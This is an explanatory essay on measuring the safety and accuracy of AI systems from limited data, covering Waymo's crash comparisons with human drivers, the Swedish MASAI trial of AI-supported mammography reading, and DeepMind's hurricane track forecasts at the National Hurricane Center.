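Waymo's chart shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The data rule out a rate above about a third of the human rate in Los Angeles, but in Atlanta they can't rule out a rate nearly twice the human one. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's description of Atlanta three months earlier, when human drivers would have had roughly 1.2 serious crashes and Waymo had none. A fleet with the same serious-crash rate as human drivers would have had a 30% chance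 of the same result.

The total depends heavily on the San Francisco area, which has 30% of the miles in the table but 56% of the expected serious crashes.

### How the human benchmark is built

The number of crashes that human drivers "would have had" is an estimate. Nobody assigned trips at random to Waymo or to a human driver, so the comparison depends on matching the two groups after the fact. Waymo starts with state databases of police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways because it has driven few miles on them. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and dividing the number of crashes by the miles of all vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

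Two adjustments raise the human crash rate. The first accounts for crashes not reported to police. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 to include them raises it by 47%. The second accounts for location, because taxis mostly drive in dense areas, where there are more passengers and more crashes. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drove there. In release notes for the data, Waymo (2025) reports that this weighting raised the human benchmarks by 18% to 29%, with the largest increase for injury crashes.

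Both adjustments are reasonable, but together they affect the estimate more than random variation in the crash counts does. Removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 74%. Also removing the location weighting lowers it to about 66%, far outside the statistical interval of 79% to 85%, which covers only that random variation. Waymo acknowledges that it has no straightforward way to put an interval on the correction for unreported crashes, which comes from several national sources and may not fit every city.

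Other errors probably make Waymo look worse in the comparison. Waymo does not correct the human rate of serious crashes for underreporting, because nobody has a suitable estimate of it, so any unreported crashes make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo also cannot adjust for night driving, which is more dangerous, because it has no data on human mileage by time of day. The human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for the two injury rates to be equal, or nearly five times too high if Waymo's rate is at the upper end of its interval.

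### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It uses mileage from Waymo, because no law requires companies to report it, and crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires every driverless operator to file.

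Those reports include many events that ordinary drivers would not report to the police, such as running over small debris. Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from the driverless data instead of adding missing crashes to the human data. After deleting duplicates, they read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies and discarded about a quarter, mostly because the incident was off the public road, was not a crash or happened under manual control. For each remaining incident, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known company's name. At least two of the three authors had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case.

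The result depends largely on which Waymo crashes count as police-reportable. Of 372 crashes in driverless operation, the authors judged 25 reportable and 39 possibly reportable. They counted both groups, for a total of 64 crashes, which is 68% fewer than the roughly 203 expected from human drivers. Counting only the 25 would make it 88% fewer. Counting all 372 against the same police-reported benchmark would give Waymo 83% more crashes than human drivers.

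Teoh and colleagues consider their choice conservative, partly because the police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they judged reportable. But the police were also involved in 16% of the crashes they judged not reportable, a much larger group. Across all companies, the police were involved in about 180 crashes, compared with the 159 judged reportable. Police involvement does not always lead to a police report, but the difference casts some doubt on whether the count errs on the high side. Raising Waymo's count in proportion would still leave 64% fewer crashes.

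The study's intervals agree with a common approximation for the ratio of two rates. If $a$ and $b$ are the two crash counts and $\hat\rho$ is the observed ratio, the limits are

$$\hat\rho \times \exp\!\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}\right)$$

For all crashes, the ratio is 0.32, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo had 14 crashes with a non-fatal injury, and the ratio for these is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), which the study reports as 81% fewer injury crashes. Another seven Waymo crashes had an unknown level of injury. If someone was hurt in all seven, the reduction would be 72%.

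Austin was the exception, with a crash rate 4% above that of human drivers. Waymo had two crashes there in 555,000 miles, against 1.9 expected. With one fewer crash, its rate would have been 48% below the human rate. The exact confidence interval runs from 13% to 374% of the human rate. According to Webull, Teoh attributed the lack of a firm conclusion to the small sample. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 38 times as far in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than its own benchmark.

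For the San Francisco area, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the IIHS benchmark of about 1.3. The correction for unreported crashes explains less than a third of this gap, even on a logarithmic scale. IIHS also used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not weight it by where Waymo drives. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the IIHS benchmark would be unfair to Waymo, because the 0.67 includes minor injuries that were never reported to the police. That comparison would give a reduction of 48% instead of 90%. When IIHS applied its stricter count to Waymo as well, the reduction in San Francisco was 76%, based on five crashes.

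### Deaths

The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crashes. Human drivers in the study had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of having no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. The study's formula can't produce an interval for zero crashes because it would require dividing by zero, but the exact method gives an upper limit for Waymo's rate that is more than three times the human rate.

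Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and publishes no separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough for one. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 271.3 million miles would include about six fatal crashes. If Waymo had one, the interval would run from 0.03 to 5.57 crashes and just exclude the number expected at the human rate. If it had two, the upper limit would be 7.22, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant. Fatal crashes would also be awkward to count. In the crash that killed the motorcyclist, the Waymo car was involved, but another vehicle struck the motorcyclist.

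### Objections to the comparison

Some critics say the average human driver is too easy a standard. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that human drivers include distracted people and people in old cars, so comparing them with new cars that have costly sensors may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that emergency braking halves rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes.

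Insurance claims offer a more direct test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with drivers of recent car models, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Recent models therefore had only about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, too little to explain Waymo's advantage. The comparison doesn't show how Waymo would fare against sober, attentive drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider that a legitimate question too, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

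A second objection is that 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car, which has no occupants to injure. About 19% of the crashes with empty cars had a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of those with occupied cars. If the two percentages had been equal, the reduction in known or possible injuries would have been about 66% instead of 75%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes and injury crashes are both down by 82%.

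According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of total safety figures can serve as public relations, playing down unusual failures, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Ahmed Banafa of San José State University says in the Webull report that crash data leave out unsafe driving that happens not to end in a collision.

Reading individual crash reports answers part of this. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 crashes and concluded that the one most clearly Waymo's fault resulted from a mechanical breakdown, not a software error. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the main cause, or possibly the main cause, in 10 of the 64 crashes they counted. But such reviews depend heavily on the operator's own descriptions, and they cover only crashes, so they cannot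 answer Banafa's objection.

### When the mix of cities and roads changes

Waymo's overall reduction in injury rate can change even if its driving stays the same in every city. Its injury rate is 90% below the human benchmark in the San Francisco area but only 65% below it in Los Angeles. If the company had driven half its San Francisco miles in Los Angeles instead, and its cars and human drivers in each city had crashed at their present rates, the overall reduction would have been 78% rather than 82%. Excluding San Francisco would make it 73%. An analyst following only the overall figure might blame a software update for a drop caused by a change in where the cars drove. Expansion into cities where Waymo has a large advantage could also hide a decline in safety elsewhere.

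Waymo's reduction in crashes also varies by crash type. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo cars rear-ended other cars 91% less often than human drivers did, but that estimate is based on two crashes. Other cars rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more, which includes no difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares each crash type's share of a company's crashes. This requires no mileage data, so the comparison can include companies that do not publish any. However, shares cannot show whether a company crashes less often, because one type's share also rises when other types become rarer.

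Both Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study exclude freeways, so neither can show how safe Waymo is there. As Waymo expands its freeway service, the comparison people use to judge it could leave out a growing share of its driving.

The rules for which crashes count have changed. In October 2024, Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity, which added four crashes that earlier releases had left out. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some crashes with under $1,000 of damage. It still requires a report if the driverless car struck something, but not always if another car struck it. No database of human drivers' crashes follows that rule, so Waymo dropped the comparison that covered crashes of all severities together. The change would lower the raw number of reports even if the cars drove no differently. Infobae reports that IIHS president David Harkey considers the present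 system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

### One record for many software versions

Waymo pools the miles from every software version it has used without a driver. It says this is normal in vehicle safety research, where studies of emergency braking combine data from several manufacturers. It also notes that splitting the record would make each part less informative. It relies on separate tests to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

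Pooling data across software versions measures how the service has performed so far, but it is a poor way to detect that the latest version is worse. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week and, at its average rate, would have a serious crash about once every 23 weeks. If an update doubled that rate, there would still be a 70% chance of no serious crash in the next four weeks, compared with 84% if the rate had not changed. If the update made the service as dangerous as human drivers, that chance would be only 3%.

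Milder crashes give an earlier warning. Waymo's cars normally have about 11 crashes with an injury in four weeks. If that rate doubled, they would have about 22, and the increase would usually be noticeable. This works only if the update affects minor and serious crashes alike. A fault that appears in one rare situation might cause few minor injuries before it causes a severe one.

### A fault inside a good average

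In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, because a child may cross in front of it. If no child is crossing, an illegal pass causes no crash, so it doesn't change any figure on Waymo's safety page.

Suppose a fault of this kind caused one serious crash per 100 million miles. Over Waymo's whole record, it would add about 2.7 crashes, nearly doubling the total number of serious crashes. Waymo would still have 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That average could be accurate even if the cars kept making a mistake that a competent driver would know to avoid. Because the whole fleet runs the same software, every car might make the mistake in the same circumstances.

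A better measure would be the number of illegal passes per stopped school bus encountered, rather than per mile. Ten illegal passes in 200 encounters would be a failure rate of 5%, with an exact interval of 2.4% to 9.0%. A failure too rare to measure per mile may be common in the situation that triggers it, so a few hundred encounters could reveal a problem that a per-mile rate does not, even over hundreds of millions of miles. But it is hard to know which situation to examine. Cameras on school buses can record violations even when there is no crash, but many other situations are not recorded this way.

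*Data* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data contained no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction. The company had found a problem serious enough to stop the service before the problem appeared in Phoenix's crash record.

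## AI in breast screening: a randomised trial of missed cancers

Waymo has to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed, because nobody randomly assigned trips to its cars or to human drivers. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, a Swedish research group randomly assigned women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. One was AI-supported reading, and the other was standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

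### A failure that takes up to two years to appear

The serious failure in screening is an interval cancer, which is found after a clear result and before the next screening. Such cancers tend to be aggressive and have a relatively poor prognosis. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, they make up around 30% of cancers in screened women. But very few women in any screening round have breast cancer, so their rate in the Swedish programme is below 2 per 1,000 women screened.

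A woman whose cancer is missed gets the same negative result as a healthy woman, and the error usually becomes apparent only when she develops symptoms. The programme invites women under 55 every 18 months and older women every two years, so counting the missed cancers from one round takes up to two years.

Many interval cancers do not result from reading errors. Some grow quickly after the screening, and others do not show on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancer and found no visible signs of cancer in 69% of them. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 cases from three-dimensional mammography, radiologists classified 17%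 as clear misses and 41% as showing nothing.

### How the trial worked

The idea came partly from *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether an AI system would have marked the tumours on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer. A trial was needed to find out whether radiologists would act on such marks, and what would happen if fewer radiologists read each image.

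In the trial described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading…*, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each examination to one of the two groups after a radiographer had taken the images. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas. They made every decision to call a woman back for further tests.

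The trial therefore measured a screening procedure rather than the AI's own error rate. The AI group had better information but fewer readers, and the results don't show how much each difference mattered.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading…*. They analysed 105,915 of the 105,934 women assigned between April 2021 and December 2022. The cancer counts in the table were calculated from the published rates and sensitivities. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared.

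| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18.

### What "non-inferior" means

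A conventional test assumes that the two methods miss cancers equally often. Here it gives a p-value of 0.41, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large. That does not show that the methods are equally good, because a trial with very few cancers would usually give a high p-value even if one method were much worse.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before the trial, the researchers chose a margin, the largest increase in failures they would accept in return for the method's other advantages. They chose 20%, because AI would save radiologists a great deal of reading. Let $R$ be the true interval cancer rate with AI divided by the true rate without it. The test starts from the assumption that AI is unacceptably worse, $R \ge 1.2$, and the data have to refute this. With 82 and 93 cancers, the approximation that fitted the insurers' Waymo study gives

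$$0.88 \times \exp\!\left(\pm1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{82}+\tfrac{1}{93}}\right) = 0.65 \text{ to } 1.18$$

The whole interval lies below 1.2, so AI-supported reading passed. If the true ratio were exactly 1.2, a result at least this favourable would occur only about 2% of the time.

The confidence interval excludes a 20% increase in interval cancers but includes an 18% increase, which at the control group's rate would mean 32 more per 100,000 women. It also includes a 35% reduction, or 62 fewer. By the same formula, only two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.2.

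Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Its registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, separately required a "statistically and clinically significantly lower" rate for superiority, and the result did not meet that condition. Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact…* (2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues as writing that the study "was not powered to show superiority". In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women…* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez treats the 12% difference as a clinically relevant improvement. It may be one, but the data are also compatible with no improvement.

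A 20% margin is also looser than it sounds, because it applies to all interval cancers, including those no reader could have seen. Suppose the Swiss share holds in Sweden, so that about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers had been visible. If AI makes no difference to the other 64, a 20% rise in the total would mean about 19 more visible cancers missed, an increase of roughly two-thirds.

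### Why the trial needed 100,000 women

A trial of 10,000 women would have about nine interval cancers in each group. Even if the two counts were equal, the confidence interval for their ratio would run from about 0.4 to 2.5, too wide to rule out a ratio above the margin of 1.2.

To find the size required, suppose first that AI-supported reading is exactly as good as double reading and each group has $d$ interval cancers. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is then $\sqrt{2/d}$. An 80% chance of passing requires

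$$d = 2\left(\frac{1.96+0.842}{\ln 1.2}\right)^2 \approx 472$$

At 1.76 cancers per 1,000 women, that means about 268,000 women in each group, or 540,000 in total. MASAI had a fifth of that number, and an AI system that matched double reading would have had about a 24% chance of passing.

Lång and colleagues calculated that 100,000 women would give at least 80% power (an 80% chance of passing), based on the programme's existing interval cancer rate. Their paper does not state the true ratio they assumed. At the rate later seen in the control group, the true ratio would have to be about 0.76 to give that power, so the plan seems to have relied on AI preventing many interval cancers. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of proving superiority.

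### What random assignment removes

Both groups came from the same towns in the same months, and the average age in each was 55.3 years at the interim analysis. A comparison group chosen this way is called a concurrent control. If the population had become older or the X-ray machines better during the trial, both groups would have changed together. A programme that compares the year before it introduced AI with the year after cannot separate such changes from the effect of AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, notes that these before-and-after audits report larger gains in detection than the randomised trial, and advises caution about the audits.

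Random assignment also makes Waymo's kind of adjustment unnecessary. The control group measures what double reading would have achieved for women who were comparable even in risk factors that nobody recorded. The groups still differ by chance, but the confidence interval accounts for this.

Incomplete reporting also does less damage. If cancer records were missing 10% of interval cancers in both groups, each rate would be too low but the ratio would stay at 0.88. With fewer cancers counted, the ratio's upper limit would rise to about 1.20, right at the margin. Equal reporting is a reasonable assumption because the women did not know which group they were in, so that knowledge could not affect how soon they saw a doctor about a lump.

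The radiologists did know which group's images they were reading. They rolled a die before each session to decide the group, which helped keep the better readers from concentrating in one group. But all the readings came from 16 radiologists at one unit, so the trial provides much more evidence about how 100,000 women's mammograms vary than about how differently radiologists might respond to AI.

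Carelessness in running a trial can make a non-inferiority test too easy to pass, because mixing up the groups makes their results more alike. MASAI had some of this mixing because it kept women in their assigned groups even when the software failed and their mammograms received standard reading. At the interim analysis this had happened to only 306 of the 39,996 women in the AI group, too few to meaningfully affect the comparison.

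### Quicker measures and what they miss

Cancers found at screening are known within weeks, so Lång and colleagues used them for a safety check on the first 80,033 women. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 per 1,000, well below the programme's usual 5. The rate was 6.1 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, and the AI group had 44% fewer readings. This was a good use of a substitute measure, because a sharp drop in detection would almost certainly have meant more missed cancers later.

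A rise in detection is harder to interpret. By the end of the trial, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If every extra detection had prevented an interval cancer, the two numbers would match. The difference of 11 is uncertain, with a 95% range from 15 more to 37 fewer, but even 37 fewer would account for less than half of the extra detections. The others were presumably cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never.

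Finding a dangerous cancer one round earlier can still help the woman, but screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm. This is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to needless treatment. Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening in London, raised this concern in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial on AI-supported mammography screening*. In the interim analysis, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of those never would. Duffy wanted to see the cancers' grades and biological subtypes.

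Lång and colleagues had acknowledged the same risk in their paper and promised a fuller description of the cancers. The later figures were more reassuring. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. Gommers and colleagues added that the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 20 millimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48). These differences favour AI, but each is small enough that it could be due to chance. Some of the small invasive cancers might also have grown too slowly to cause harm.

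Sensitivity rose significantly, by 6.7 percentage points, but this is not necessarily stronger evidence than the interval cancer rate. Sensitivity counts cancers found at screening in both its numerator and its denominator, so finding more harmless cancers raises it even if no missed cancer is avoided. Adding 76 harmless cancers to the 262 found at screening in the control group, and leaving its 93 interval cancers unchanged, would raise sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4%, which is most of the reported improvement.

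This concern has arisen with earlier technologies. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which an older generation of computer-aided detection was followed by a 34% rise in in situ cancers, which was not statistically significant, and no rise in invasive ones. Three-dimensional mammography finds more cancers than standard mammography, but they consider the evidence that it reduces interval cancers unconvincing. In a Dutch randomised trial, however, inviting women with extremely dense breasts for magnetic resonance imaging halved the interval cancer rate.

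Past screening results can mislead in another way when researchers use them to test AI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. That percentage leaves out the cancers the radiologists missed, which AI would have to find to do better than the radiologists did.

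### One screening round and one software version

The first women entered MASAI in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026. The results all come from Transpara version 1.7.0, one make of X-ray machine and one Swedish programme. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian examinations. Version 2.1 gave the top risk score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. These cancers can be counted sooner than interval cancers, which are the ones radiologists had missed. Version 2.1 was no better at flagging interval cancers, giving the top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the old version.

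Lång and colleagues anticipated the problem and planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could run later versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. This retesting is much faster than a new trial, but it cannot show how radiologists would have responded to the new scores. Lång and colleagues also warned that radiologists might come to rely too heavily on AI over time, and said any programme adopting AI would need to monitor the AI's performance.

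American radiologists described further limitations of the trial in Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer* (2026). Wendie Berg and Stamatia Destounis pointed out that one screening round cannot show whether the benefits last. Amy Patel noted that American mammograms usually have a single reader, so the trial's comparison with double reading does not directly apply there. Gommers and colleagues list the use of one screening round, one software system and one machine manufacturer among their study's limitations.

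England launched a larger trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If half of them received AI-supported reading and interval cancers were as common as in Sweden, a system that only matched standard reading would have about a 90% chance of passing MASAI's test. The trial would still have only about a 60% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction in interval cancers.

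## DeepMind's hurricane forecasts: averaging error over seasons

Weather models are easier to compare than ways of reading mammograms. A screening trial has to assign each woman to one way of reading or the other, but any number of models can forecast the same storm, and each model's error can be measured within days. The difficulty is that there are few storms. An average Atlantic season has only 14 strong enough to be named, and some seasons are much harder to forecast than others.

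The National Hurricane Center (NHC), the US government office that forecasts hurricanes in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. Google DeepMind trained one of them on decades of global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the Miami hurricane specialist Michael Lowry calls it by far the best computer model that forecasters have seen. Every forecast misses by some distance, so analysts test that claim by averaging the size of the misses instead of calculating a rate, as they would for crashes or cancers. A serious failure is a miss large enough to put the warnings on the wrong coast.

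### How the Hurricane Center measures a miss

While a storm lasts, NHC issues a forecast every six hours, giving the position of the storm's centre and the speed of its strongest winds at eight times between 12 hours and five days ahead. After the season, NHC staff work out where each storm went and how strong it was, and call the result the best track. Track error is the distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast position and the best-track position, in nautical miles (one is 1.15 ordinary miles). Intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual wind speeds in knots, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low.

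Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, turn these errors into skill. If $e_b$ is the baseline's average error and $e_f$ the forecast's, then

$$\text{skill} = 100\% \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

The baselines are simple statistical models that use no information about the current state of the atmosphere. CLIPER5 forecasts track by combining the storm's present motion (persistence) with the behaviour of past storms (climatology). Decay-SHIFOR5 forecasts intensity, measured as wind speed, in the same way and weakens the storm over land. If CLIPER5 misses by 400 nautical miles and the official forecast by 160, the official forecast has 60% skill.

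NHC compares models only on forecasts of the same storms at the same hours. Otherwise a model that had been offline during the hardest storms would look better than one that had forecast them all. The GFS, the US government's main global weather model, finishes each run about an hour after the official forecast has gone out, so NHC takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength. It does the same with every other late model.

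### A hard season with good forecasts

In 2025, NHC's Atlantic intensity errors were 40 to 50% above the mean of the previous five years at lead times of 60 to 120 hours. The increase reflects a harder season rather than much worse forecasting. Three of the season's five hurricanes reached Category 5, the strongest class, and storms that strengthen fast are hard to forecast. The baseline's errors rose by even more, up to 90%. At five days, the official error rose from a five-year mean of 13.6 knots to 20.4, and the baseline's from 19.9 to 37.8, so skill rose from 32% to 46%. Skill stayed near its record across all lead times.

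The season also shows the effect of setting a target for raw error. Under a federal law on government performance, NHC had a 2025 target of 10 knots for its average two-day intensity error in the Atlantic. It missed the target, with an error of 13.7 knots. The baseline's two-day error was 40% above its five-year mean. If the target had been raised by the same percentage, it would have been 14 knots, and NHC would have met it.

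The baseline measures the difficulty of track forecasts better at short lead times than at long ones. An unpublished NHC study of 1990 to 2009 found that CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at one day, 40% at three days and 23% at five. For intensity, the share was between 50% and 69% at every lead time. A regression on the baseline would therefore cut the standard deviation of the yearly track errors by 43% at one day (because $\sqrt{1-0.67}$ is 0.57) but by only 12% at five days.

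Skill is a cruder adjustment than a regression because it assumes that official errors rise in proportion to the baseline's. If they rise more slowly, a hard season raises skill even when forecasting has not improved. This may explain part of the increase from 32% to 46%.

The CLIPER5 baseline's error on a single storm is a poor guide to how hard that storm was to forecast. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* describes how the models' early tracks for Storm Imelda split into two groups because a second storm, Humberto, was close enough to pull it off course. CLIPER5 contains nothing about neighbouring storms, so its error could not reflect that difficulty. Conversely, a storm that turns sharply under the influence of a weather system that every modern model handles well will produce a large CLIPER5 error, although it was easy to forecast. Over a season, these mismatches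 partly cancel out.

### DeepMind's first season

The table gives average track errors for 2025, in nautical miles, from NHC's like-for-like comparison. DeepMind's entry is the average of an ensemble, a set of forecasts the model produces for the same storm.

| Basin and lead time | Forecasts compared | Official | DeepMind | GFS | CLIPER5 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 170 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 46.0 | 88.8 |
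| Atlantic, 2 days | 135 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 78.9 | 191.0 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 103 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 128.6 | 293.5 |
| Atlantic, 4 days | 78 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 221.3 | 377.2 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 59 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 362.3 | 428.8 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 157 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 71.6 |
| Eastern Pacific, 2 days | 116 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 54.5 | 149.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 87 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 78.2 | 230.9 |
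| Eastern Pacific, 4 days | 66 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 119.0 | 323.2 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 49 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 159.1 | 403.7 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15 to 18% smaller than those of the official forecasts one to three days ahead, and about the same at four and five days. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind had no advantage at one day, but its errors were 22 to 27% smaller at four and five days. There is no obvious reason for the model to do better at short range in one ocean and at long range in the other, and with so few storms, chance could produce this pattern.

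DeepMind's intensity forecasts were less impressive. In the Atlantic, their errors were within 1.5 knots of the official forecasts' errors at every lead time, sometimes smaller and sometimes larger. In the eastern Pacific, they were 8 to 27% larger than the official ones. GFS did worse than DeepMind in both oceans. Its three-day error was 25.8 knots in the Atlantic, compared with 14.6 for DeepMind, and 17.1 knots in the eastern Pacific, compared with 12.9.

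DeepMind's forecasts were not available at the start of the season, so the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. The official forecast is also not independent of DeepMind's, because NHC's forecasters had DeepMind's output when they made it. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) suggests this is why official track errors were below their five-year average even though GFS, normally one of the main models NHC uses, had its worst five-day errors in 20 years. If so, the comparison understates DeepMind's contribution.

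### One storm and the gap with GFS

DeepMind's five-day track error in the Atlantic was 52% smaller than that of GFS, a gap of 189 nautical miles. Much of this gap came from Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in October 2025. GFS kept forecasting that Melissa would turn out to sea, but it didn't. According to Local 10, GFS's average five-day error for the storm was about 500 miles, or 434 nautical miles.

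Melissa's weight in the average can be worked out roughly. NHC issued its first advisory on October 21 and its last, the National Hurricane Center's *Post-Tropical Cyclone Melissa Advisory Number 41* (2025), on October 31, at four a day. A five-day forecast counts only if the storm is still a tropical cyclone five days later, which leaves about 20 of the 59 forecasts in the table. Without them, the average GFS error would be

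$$\frac{59\times 362.3 \;-\; 20\times 434}{39} \approx 325 \text{ nautical miles}$$

Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, put the official five-day error for Melissa at around 100 nautical miles, and Reinhart describes DeepMind's track forecasts as comparable or slightly better. Taking 100 for DeepMind as well, its average without Melissa would be 211. The gap with GFS falls from 189 to about 115 nautical miles, and DeepMind's advantage from 52% to 35%. One storm out of 11 accounted for around 60% of the total difference between the two models. (Local 10's figure for GFS is preliminary. If it was really in nautical miles, the gap without Melissa would be only 81.)

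Dropping Melissa would make the comparison a worse guide to which model to trust, because a good forecast mattered most for that storm. The calculation only shows how much the gap between the models depends on whether a season happens to include a storm that one of them forecasts badly.

A second reason for caution is that GFS is a single forecast, while DeepMind's entry is an average of many. Averaging usually reduces error for any model, because it cancels some of the random error in the individual forecasts. NHC also scores the average of the ensemble that runs on GFS, and its five-day Atlantic error was 192 nautical miles, compared with 362 for the single GFS run. DeepMind's advantage over that average was 10% at five days but 34% at three.

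### 240 forecasts of 13 storms

NHC issued 240 official forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025, but they covered only 13 storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. If the errors of two forecasts for the same storm have a correlation of 0.5 (an illustrative figure), the effective sample size is $240/(1+17.5\times0.5)$, or about 25. Issuing forecasts every hour would multiply their number by six but raise the effective sample size only to 26, so getting much more information requires more storms.

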